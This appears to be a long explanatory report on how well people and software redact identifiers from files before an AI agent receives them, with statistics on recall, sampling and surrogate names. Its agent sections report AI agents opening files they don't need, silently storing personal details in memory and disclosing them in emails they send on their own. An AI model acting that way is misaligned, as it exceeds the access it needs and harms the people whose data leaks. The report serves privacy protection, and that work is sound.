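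Human reviewers catch some of the identifiers that software misses. In *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022) added their institution's name and staff titles to the Philter program's list of words to remove, then ran the program on 480 eye-clinic notes. Two ophthalmologists read the notes several times afterward and found ten remaining identifiers: seven names of private clinics, two mistyped dates such as "1//2019", and an address.

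Ten missed identifiers in 480 notes is a good result, but the true number may be higher, because both doctors could have overlooked the same ones. The doctors also did not correct Philter's removal of harmless words, such as "Ahmed", the name of a glaucoma implant. Philter removed an average of 6.3 harmless words per note, or about 300 for every identifier it missed.

Other reviewers have done much worse with machine-prepared text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by AI and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted. Checking for medical mistakes is different from looking for names, but in both cases the reviewer receives text that already looks finished.

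Speed is another concern. In *OpenVeil* (2026), which describes a tool for hiding people in video, a reviewer checked 3,194 frames, typically spending 0.6 seconds on each, and deleted 1,763 of the software's boxes and added 18. That pace may be fine for spotting a mistaken box, such as one around a calf, and the software had missed very few people. But a paralegal who checked highlighted names that quickly would not be reading the sentences between them.

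### Letting the software search last

The paralegal can avoid this temptation by redacting the file before she sees any marks. The software then searches what is left. If she accepts every correct warning, the same identifiers are removed as when she and the software work separately, and she can reject false alarms instead of losing the text. If the software runs in the cloud, its provider also receives only the identifiers she missed.

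Software does find things at this stage, as it did after the MIT doctors and the Bordeaux experts had finished.

The weak point is how she handles the warnings. If she wrongly dismisses one correct warning in ten, perhaps because the previous five were false, combined recall drops from 0.991 to 0.972, and the share of files with ten identifiers in which none are missed drops from 91% to 76%. She might also read less carefully because she knows the software will check the file after her.

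### Searching for what she already knows

A paralegal usually knows her client's name, address and date of birth, so software can search for them without having to recognize names in general. The Epstein release showed what can happen when nobody searches the finished files this way.

Fernandes, Cloete and colleagues (2013), in *Development and evaluation of a de-identification procedure for a case register*, tested the idea on psychiatric records in London. Their program took each patient's details, including the names of relatives and other contacts, from the fields staff fill in at registration, then searched that patient's notes for those details. It looked for many forms of each one. For a birth date of August 20, 1987, it tried "20/08/1987", "20.8.87", "20th of Aug 1987" and several others.

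On 500 notes, the program removed 97.6% of the listed details, and 98.8% of what it removed was correct. The 97.6% recall covers only details that staff had entered in the fields, and misspelled names still got through. On a different set of notes, recall was 88.5%, compared with 78.1% for a trained detector. Fernandes and colleagues also put the records behind strict access controls.

The paralegal can build a similar list in a few minutes. It should include nicknames, likely misspellings, relatives, account numbers and every date format she has noticed in the file. Whenever she finds a new name, she should add it and search again. The annotation software that South and colleagues used had a button that searched for other copies of whatever the annotator had just marked. Marks made this way took 5.2 seconds each and were almost never wrong, but the annotators used the button for under 4%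 of their marks.

### Planting test identifiers

A search for known details won't find names that the redactor doesn't know are in the file. To estimate how many of those she misses, a colleague can hide invented identifiers in a copy of the file before she redacts it, then count how many remain.

Suppose the colleague plants 20 items and the paralegal removes 18. Her estimated recall is 90%, but with so few items, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Even if she removed all 20, she could still be missing about one in seven. Planting is therefore better for detecting a clearly bad process, such as one that misses five of the 20, than for confirming a good one.

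Larger tests give more precise estimates. Maier and colleagues inserted invented identifiers into 400 German hospital letters, and their 13 detectors missed only one of 2,800 mentions of people. But 9.5% of the letters still contained an identifier of some kind, so a test that inserted only names would have greatly understated the failure rate.

The planted items also have to be as hard to find as the real ones. Someone who plants "John Smith" at the top of a page will learn little about whether misspelled surnames in email signatures get caught. Software can also detect invented identifiers at a different rate from real ones. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026) cites a 2010 experiment in which a detector trained on real records found 97.8% of the identifiers in other real records, but only 81.6% after the researchers replaced those identifiers with invented ones.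 A test with planted identifiers would have made that detector look much worse than it was.

### Reading a random sample

An organization with thousands of files can't reread them all, but it can read a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the files contain a leak, the chance that *n* randomly chosen files are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So a reviewer who finds no leaks in *n* randomly chosen files can be 95% confident only that the true leak rate is below about 3/*n*.

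For example, the clinic clerk has 2,000 redacted letters, reads 100 of them and finds no leaks. The true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 60 letters with a leak. To lower that limit to one letter in 1,000, she would have to read 3,000 letters, more than she has.

The rule also holds only if she notices every leak in the letters she reads. If she notices 81% of them, reading 100 letters is equivalent to checking about 81 perfectly, and the limit rises to 3.7%, or 74 letters.

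Small samples are especially likely to miss rare but serious failures. If one page in 1,000 exposes a victim, as the Justice Department said of the Epstein files, a random sample of 100 pages will contain no such page about 90% of the time.

It makes sense to sample the files that the software passed as clean, because otherwise nobody may ever look at them. *OpenVeil* checked 300 frames that its software had labeled as empty and found a person in one. With one failure in a sample of *n*, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, so the true rate here could be as high as 1.6%.

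For a single client file, sampling is much less useful, because the paralegal can read all 40 pages again.

### Replacing identifiers with false ones

Even careful checkers sometimes miss a name. If the paralegal has replaced all the other names with "[NAME]", the one she missed is obviously real. Replacing them with realistic false names instead, which researchers call hiding in plain sight, may prevent a reader from telling which name is real.

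Replacing identifiers with false values takes some care. In *SHIELD* (2026), a collection of real clinical notes, researchers moved all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, so the time between events stayed correct. They replaced each record number with another of the same length and format. A paralegal could still build a chronology from dates shifted this way, but a filing deadline calculated from them would be wrong.

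Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues (2026), in *GHMSCHRFT*, tested how well the method hides mistakes in Dutch medical reports. They gave five readers 100 reports and told them to look for real identifiers that the software had missed. The reports contained 21 that a person could reasonably have spotted, among 1,039 false identifiers. The best reader found three, and all five together found five. They marked 185 passages, 179 of them wrongly, and no reader did better than random guessing.

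With only 21 leaks, the exact rates are uncertain. The readers also had no outside knowledge of the patients, whereas a neighbor who already knew a patient's name could have spotted it at once. Still, *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier test that supports the same conclusion, in which human readers missed about 70% of leaked identifiers.

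This protection makes checking harder, because a colleague who reviews the file after the replacement has the same trouble as the Dutch readers. The paralegal should therefore finish checking before she inserts the false names.

Software can distinguish leaked identifiers from false ones more often. *The machine giveth and the machine taketh away* (Carrell, Cronkite and Li, 2019) tested a "parrot attack", in which the attacker builds a detector that imitates the one used to clean the notes. If the copy fails to recognize a name, the original probably missed it too, so the name is likely to be real. The attacker identified 211 of 310 leaks (68%) but also mistook 191 false identifiers for real ones, so just over half of the guesses were right.

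Using the same false name throughout a note creates another weakness. If "Sandy" becomes "Sara" everywhere else, a single leftover "Sandy" stands out. Osborne and colleagues tried changing the false name about half the time. They simulated software that missed one identifier in 1,000, using hospital records with an average of 388 important identifiers each. The share of documents that exposed an identifier was 27.1% with one consistent false name and 0.1% with changing names.

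That comparison depends on its definition of exposure. A real name counted as exposed only if it appeared more often than the most repeated false name, and nobody tried to find the real names. Changing a person's false name from one mention to the next would also make most client files useless to an agent, which couldn't tell whether Sara and Maria were the same person. For a chronology, the paralegal needs consistent names, so she has to accept some of this risk.

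False names may also make it harder for a language model to identify someone. Maier and colleagues gave a model passages from European human rights judgments and asked it to choose the right person from ten names. It was right 34% of the time when the passage had placeholders and 11% when it had false names, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers think the model had memorized some of these public cases, and that the false names interfered with its recall.

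An attacker can undo much of that advantage by replacing the false names with placeholders. When the researchers did this, they got exactly the same text as the placeholder version, which the model had identified three times as often. On the hospital letters, which were less likely to be in its training data, the model did little better than chance with either version. A private client file is probably more like the letters.

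*SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which researchers asked the AI model Claude to recover the original details from messages with false identifiers. Claude recovered none in 100 attempts, so by the 3/*n* rule the true recovery rate could be up to 3%.

However, a description can still identify someone after the names are replaced. Osborne and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model at first failed to recognize celebrities from descriptions whose identifiers had been replaced with false ones. After the researchers reworded their request, it recognized 69% of the descriptions.

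## Relying on a person to clean the task an agent receives

No published study appears to have measured how well people redact files for an AI agent. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people edited chatbot transcripts, rewrote short messages or redacted ordinary documents. We have to infer the rest from medical notes, court filings and tests of what agents do with the data they can access.

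### How well people clean text for AI systems

In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people in the United States about using AI in job interviews. Afterward, one group could edit their transcripts freely. A second group could also edit freely, with help from an AI system that flagged identifying details and suggested replacements. A third group couldn't edit at all.

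| | Free editing | Editing with AI warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Change in identifying details | up 2.6% | down 41.2% |
| People who reduced their identifying details | 22.6% | 71.2% |
| Edits that reduced identifying details | 19% | 95% |

People who edited freely often fixed typos, changed answers or added explanations, and some of the additions revealed more about them. The researchers hadn't asked them to anonymize anything, so this doesn't test their best effort. But it suggests that letting people review a text achieves little unless something draws their attention to the risk. Even with the warnings, people left in more than half of the details. The quarter of people who had disclosed the most removed 36% of their details, compared with 62% for the quarter who had disclosed the least.

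People do much better when redaction is the task. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) gave 85 people passages of about 25 lines from emails and from legal, medical, financial and other documents. On average, people redacted 89.4% of the items the researchers considered sensitive regardless of context. Partly covered items counted as redacted, so the figure somewhat overstates how well people did.

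The study's participants redacted only 47.7% of the items whose sensitivity depends on context. Some removed nearly all of these items and others hardly any. The researchers, who work for the technology company A10 Networks, don't count it as an error when someone leaves such an item in. But a paralegal cleaning a task for an agent has to decide about each one, and the result would depend heavily on which paralegal did the work.

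Hiding a fact that the text only implies is harder still. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people short online comments and told them which trait an AI model could infer from each, such as the writer's occupation or birthplace. The participants then rewrote the comments to try to prevent the inference. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's when it was given the same information.

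Many people changed the wording but left the clue in. One person asked to hide a writer's business degree deleted "career-wise" and kept "MBA". Before the researchers revealed the trait, participants were only slightly better than chance at recognizing what a model could infer. A paralegal has to both find the clue and remove it, since nobody tells her which sentence identifies her client.

### How often people skip the step

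Some people don't redact at all. Kotzki, Massonnet Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Health Professional Students’ Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements*, surveyed students at a French university. Of the 204 who had used AI during a placement, 48 (23.5%) said they had entered information that identified a patient at least once. Ninety-six (47%) said they had entered real medical content they believed was anonymous, though nobody checked whether it was.

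Only 8.5% of the invited students responded, so the true rates could be quite different. Some students may also have been reluctant to admit breaking the rules, even anonymously.

Usage logs avoid that problem. *Physician Use of Large Language Models* examined 106,942 queries from physicians in China and found a person's name in only 0.9% of them. This is reassuring about how much patient information reaches the AI provider, but, as with the court filings, a low rate doesn't show that people redact well. Most of the queries were about writing, translation, research or software, and under 4% were about clinical medicine, so most probably never had a patient's name to remove.

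About 60% of the names were in queries about writing and editing. Someone who pastes in an existing document can easily include a name, and people give documents to agents too.

People also skip material they don't think of as identifying. *Preparing tomorrow's physicians for AI-driven healthcare* surveyed medical students, interns and residents about what they shouldn't share with general AI tools. Depending on the group, 82% to 91% chose patients' names, 53% to 64% chose clinical notes, and only 18% to 41% chose medical images.

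Many people may not think to mask details. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a small study of students, all participants initially said they would protect sensitive information by leaving it out. Only three mentioned replacing or disguising particular details. Leaving information out works for a general question, but our paralegal can't leave out the client file when she wants a chronology of it.

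### What an agent can find for itself

A simple chatbot without memory or connected files receives only what someone types, pastes or uploads. An agent can look for more information, and it may do so even when no attacker or unusual instruction prompts it to.

In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) built 1,182 office tasks that an agent could complete using a limited set of data, then recorded whether the agent took in personal information it didn't need. For example, an agent that needed a Word report might also open a spreadsheet with the same name. The table shows six of the ten models they tested. The first four are open models, which an organization can run on its own computers.

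| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks in which it took in unneeded personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 71% | 11% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80% | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 29% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 52% |

The researchers deliberately put the extra data within easy reach, so these rates don't measure how often this happens in a real office. The models are also no longer new. But if our paralegal saves a redacted PDF next to the original Word file, an agent may open both.

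An agent can produce a good result and still mishandle data. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees and processing refunds. No agent did all of them correctly and safely. Agents often completed a task but read records they didn't need or disclosed information to the wrong people. A paralegal who receives a good chronology wouldn't know from it what else the agent had opened.

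Agents can also combine details from separate files, as in the earlier example where a letter reveals the client's job and an email reveals her town. The paralegal therefore has to consider the combined contents of everything the agent can read.

### What an agent remembers and passes on

An agent with memory can bring back a name that the paralegal has removed from every file. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested the memory of five commercial AI agents in June and July 2026. The researchers invented users with 83 personal details and mentioned those details in ordinary conversations, without asking the agents to remember them. ChatGPT stored 81% of the details and Claude 31%.

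The memory settings didn't show users all of this. When the researchers asked about specific details, they found an average of 21 percentage points more than the settings displayed. Deleting everything helped, but ChatGPT still gave the correct detail in response to 27% of the direct questions. Gemini gave none in response to direct questions, but revealed a few details when prompted less directly.

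A document's wording can also affect what an agent stores. Claude kept none of the users' direct identifiers from ordinary conversations, but it kept half of them when they appeared in pasted text with phrases such as "remember this", which are common in client correspondence.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. ChatGPT had saved more than 95% of its memory entries without an explicit request from the user. The study identified requests by searching for phrases such as "save to memory", so it may have missed some. ChatGPT also sometimes turned a passing mention of a symptom into a lasting note about a diagnosis.

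Whether a paralegal's redaction works depends partly on what she has already given the agent. If she gave it an unredacted letter about the client last month, the agent may recognize the client from the facts in today's redacted file.

An agent may then pass a stored detail to someone else. Gemini was the only agent in Jarin and colleagues' study that would send emails on its own. It disclosed the stored detail to the recipient in 31.9% of the tests, although the conversation that led to the email hadn't included it. Gemini mostly protected direct identifiers, but its emails revealed some users' health problems, immigration status and family conflicts. The researchers designed this test to show that such leaks are possible, so the rate for ordinary emails is probably lower.

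The risk grows with each task. Suppose the paralegal misses her client's name in 2% of tasks, and she redacts a new copy of the file for each of 20 tasks on the same case. If the misses are independent, she has a 33% chance of exposing the name at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰). She could reduce this by redacting the file once, checking it carefully and reusing that copy, though any name she missed would then be in every task.

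### One legal task from file to letter

Suppose the paralegal's client has a boundary dispute with a neighbor. The paralegal removes the client's name and address from the 40-page file, then asks an agent for a chronology and a letter to the neighbor's lawyer. The agent has access to the web and to the firm's files and email. The table shows where the client's name could reappear.

| Step | How the name can return |
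|---|---|
| The paralegal uploads the redacted PDF. | The name is still in the file name or under a black box. |
| The agent notices that the date of a land survey is missing. | It opens the original file in the same folder. |
| It checks the order of events. | It searches the firm's email and finds the client's signature. |
| It uses its memory of earlier work. | An invoice from last month connects the dispute to the client. |
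| It looks up the property online. | A public record gives the owner's name. |
| It drafts the letter. | It uses the name it has found. |
| The paralegal saves the finished letter. | The letter, which now has the client's real name, goes into a folder the agent can read during its next task. |

How carefully the paralegal redacted the PDF makes no difference in steps two through five. Her work protects the client only if the agent can't get the same information elsewhere.

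The last step is to put the client's name back, since the firm can't send a letter on behalf of "[CLIENT]". The risk is easy to overlook because the name belongs in the letter. If the paralegal asks the agent to do it, she gives the provider the name she spent an hour removing. She should replace the placeholder in her own word processor and save the letter where the agent can't open it.

A clinic clerk would have the same problem with a summary of referral letters. The summary needs the patient's name before it goes into the medical record, and an agent with access to that record could read the name there the next time.

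### When a missed name does little harm

Most of these leaks would probably have no visible consequences. A leak to an AI provider that has signed a suitable contract is very different from a leak to the public, and the provider's staff have little reason to look for a client in a boundary dispute. An employee who saw the client's surname might learn only that someone with that name had hired a lawyer. Ford and colleagues found little evidence that anyone had been harmed through re-identification, even after large leaks of health records.

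Contracts can limit how a provider uses the text and how long it keeps it. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a Stanford trial in which researchers sent transcripts to AI models through the providers' programming interfaces. The providers' terms prohibited training on the text and typically limited storage to 30 days.

The researchers found no direct identifiers in the transcripts, but the text still mentioned schools, employers and the first names of friends and relatives. They therefore shared verbatim transcripts outside the team only with the AI services. This seems sensible, because text can be safe enough to send to a provider under contract without being safe to publish.

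A firm can reasonably accept an occasional missed name when its contract covers every company that receives the text, the agent can't send anything out by itself, and the details left after redaction would be fairly harmless if someone saw them.

It is much weaker if the paralegal uses a personal account whose provider trains on what she enters. It also fails when the likely reader already knows the person, because a contract with the provider can't prevent an agent from emailing the wrong relative. The Hertfordshire medical practice, for example, gave a father the contact details of his estranged partner.

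Someone with a reason to look may also need very little to identify people in redacted data. In *Putting Privacy to the Test* (2026), a researcher prepared study data by replacing participants' personal codewords with random numbers. Colleagues who tried to identify the participants found the full names of four.

Redaction therefore matters most when the other protections are weak. A missed name is probably a small problem if there is a good contract and a closed system. Otherwise, the paralegal's reading may be the client's only protection, and names could be exposed at the error rates given in the earlier sections.

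### Limiting what the agent can open

The simplest alternative is to give the agent less access. The paralegal can put the redacted file in an otherwise empty folder, disconnect the agent from the firm's email and turn off its memory.

An agent that takes in less unneeded data may do its tasks almost as well. Every task in PrivacyPeek could be completed without such data. Claude Sonnet 4 took it in two and a half times as often as GPT-5.1 but completed only about one more task in 100. But across all ten models, those that completed more tasks tended to take in more unneeded data, so a firm can't assume that a better model will take in less.

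Telling the agent to respect privacy isn't a good substitute for restricting its access. Zhang and colleagues found that such instructions prevented only a small fraction of the unnecessary access.

The main drawback of a closed folder is inconvenience. If the file doesn't include the date of the land survey, the agent can't find it, and the paralegal has to look it up herself.

Some firms want an agent to search thousands of documents, which nobody could redact by hand. They could instead filter each passage at the moment the agent retrieves it. Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *SD-RAG*, describe a system that does this in four steps:

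1. An administrator writes rules in ordinary language, such as "hide the names of patients".
2. The system matches each rule with the passages it is most likely to apply to.
3. When someone asks a question, the system retrieves the relevant passages and their rules. One language model then removes or rewrites the sensitive parts.
4. A second language model answers the question using only the filtered text.

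The second model can't reveal a name it never received, even if someone tricks it into ignoring its instructions. The system scored up to 58% higher on privacy than the methods it was compared with. But it relies on a language model to find the sensitive text, and it doesn't automatically apply rules implied by the ones it was given, so if an administrator hides patients' names but forgets their nicknames, the nicknames may appear in the answers.

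### Using placeholders and restoring the names later

Placeholders let the agent follow who did what without knowing who the people are. *Rescriber* (2024) tested a tool that suggests placeholders or vaguer wording before someone sends a prompt to a chatbot. The study's 12 users were satisfied with the chatbot's answer in 84% of their attempts.

Participants removed an average of 3.7 details from an email the researchers supplied but only 1.3 from their own examples, possibly because they chose harmless ones for a recorded session. The tool was much less useful for hiding facts that the text implied. In Wang and colleagues' test, its placeholders prevented the model's inference in only 24% of the comments where the tool found something to change.

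Capable models can often give useful answers without the personal details in a prompt. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) measured how much of this detail researchers could remove and still get a useful answer. With GPT-5, they could delete 85.7% of the personal details in open-ended requests and make another 8.6% less specific. With the smallest model tested, they could delete only 19.3%.

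These figures are the best possible result, because the researchers could try different versions and compare the answers. A paralegal has to choose a version before seeing any answer, and would sometimes delete a detail that mattered.

How much a deletion hurts the answer depends on the task. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed sensitive statements one at a time from 384 prompts and used a second model to score the answers. The scores have no natural unit, so only their relative sizes matter. When the user wanted the model to carry out a specific task, removing a statement about their relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points. Removing a statement about their health raised it by 0.19, probably because the health information was a distraction.

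False details can harm a model's answer more than missing ones. In the same kind of task, answers scored 14 points lower when a health statement was replaced with a false one than when it was deleted, because the model relied on the false information. But when the user mainly wanted a supportive conversation, a false health detail worked slightly better than a deletion.

For a chronology, the paralegal can therefore replace names consistently with little loss, but she shouldn't invent a diagnosis or a payment. If one of those must be removed, a visible gap is safer. Deleting a detail may also do nothing for privacy if another detail reveals the same thing. Liu and colleagues give the example of a prompt that says someone is a student and spends their time studying.

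### Encrypting or blurring the values

*Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that treats two kinds of sensitive values differently. For one kind, such as card and Social Security numbers, the model usually needs only the format. The system therefore encrypts a 16-digit card number into another 16-digit number, then decrypts it with the user's secret key when the answer arrives.

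For an age or a salary, the model needs a value close to the real one, so Preempt adds random noise. The noise follows a rule called metric differential privacy. If *x* and *x′* are two possible true values, the probability of seeing any particular output *y* must satisfy

P(*y* given *x*) ≤ e^(ε × distance between *x* and *x′*) × P(*y* given *x′*)

A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. If ε is 0.1 per year of age, any output is at most 1.35 times (e^0.3) as likely for a 47-year-old as for a 50-year-old, so the output is weak evidence of which of them wrote the prompt. For a 47-year-old and a 77-year-old, the ratio can be as high as 20 (e^3). The method hides someone's exact age, but it may still reveal whether they are middle-aged or old.

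Preempt reduced the quality of the model's output only slightly. The model's answers were all correct in information retrieval tests, and its translations were almost as good as before. Its answers to questions about long texts had a similarity score of 0.934 to those it gave without Preempt.

But Preempt can only protect the values it detects, so a number its detector misses reaches the provider unchanged. It also doesn't address facts that the rest of the text implies. Adding noise would be a poor choice for our paralegal's letter, where the exact dates and amounts matter.

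In principle, a provider could run a model on fully encrypted text without seeing it, so no one would need to find the identifiers first. But this is extremely slow. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report that a single run of BERT, a small and old language model, took more than 16 minutes with the best methods.

### Running the model locally

If the model runs on the firm's own computers, no outside provider receives the text. Close to half of the 11 prompt-protection tools that Ganesh and colleagues examined used this approach.

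In PrivacyPeek, the open models completed 54% to 80% of the tasks, and the provider-hosted models completed 80% to 86%. The best open model trailed the best hosted one by about 6.5 percentage points, but the gap was much larger for models small enough to run comfortably on an ordinary laptop. Newer models may perform differently, and a 40-page client file could be harder than the test tasks.

Running a model locally only keeps the client's data from an outside provider. If the model has access to email and the web, it can still send the client's name to the wrong person or include it in a search. Even the smallest model in Zhang and colleagues' test sometimes took in personal data it didn't need. A firm that runs its own model still has to limit what the agent can open and where it can send information.

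### What to expect from 1,000 tasks

We can use the error rates from earlier sections to estimate what would happen if a firm redacted files for 1,000 agent tasks. The estimate assumes that:

- each file has exactly ten identifiers that need removing, or 10,000 in total;
- people find the same share of them as they did in the original studies, most of which used medical notes;
- everything they mark is properly deleted from the file;
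- the agent reads only the redacted file.

The last two columns give the same two extremes as for the MIT notes, first with independent misses and then with misses so clustered that readers miss all ten identifiers in some files and none in the others.

| Who redacts | Recall | Identifiers missed | Tasks with a miss, if independent | Tasks with a miss, if fully clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average MIT doctor | 0.81 | 1,900 | 878 | 190 |
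| The average person in RedactionBench | 0.894 | 1,060 | 674 | 106 |
| Two MIT doctors | 0.94 | 600 | 461 | 60 |
| Three MIT doctors | 0.98 | 200 | 183 | 20 |
| Software, plus one doctor reading separately | 0.985 | 150 | 140 | 15 |

The last row shows the hypothetical pairing from the previous section, in which the software finds 95% of the identifiers and the doctor misses 31% of the rest.

As with the MIT notes, the truth is probably closer to the independent figures, so a firm with one average reader should expect most of its tasks to contain an identifier the reader missed.

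Most of those wouldn't be the client's name. The two new readers in the Cincinnati study found 95% and 98% of names. If each file mentions the client by name once, readers like them would leave the name in 20 to 50 of the 1,000 files. If each file mentions the name five times and the misses are independent, they would leave it at least once in 96 to 226 files.

The estimate gets worse if some of the ten identifiers require judgment. Suppose two of them are details such as a town or an unusual job, and people remove these only 47.7% of the time, as they did with context-dependent items in RedactionBench. If people remove the other eight 89.4% of the time, about 907 tasks would still contain at least one identifier.

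The assumption that the agent reads only the redacted file is also optimistic. Suppose the agent can access the originals and opens them in 21% of tasks, the rate at which GPT-5.1 took in unneeded data in PrivacyPeek. That rate is only an illustration, because PrivacyPeek's tasks were designed to elicit this behavior. The table shows how many of the 1,000 tasks would then expose an identifier, assuming that redaction misses are independent of each other and of what the agent opens.

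| | One average MIT doctor | Software plus one doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Originals within reach | 903 | 317 |
| Originals out of reach | 878 | 140 |
| Originals within reach, but perfect redaction | 206 | 206 |

If a firm relies on one average reader, finding more of the identifiers would help far more than moving the originals. Once the firm adds good software, moving the originals would prevent more exposures than even perfect redaction.
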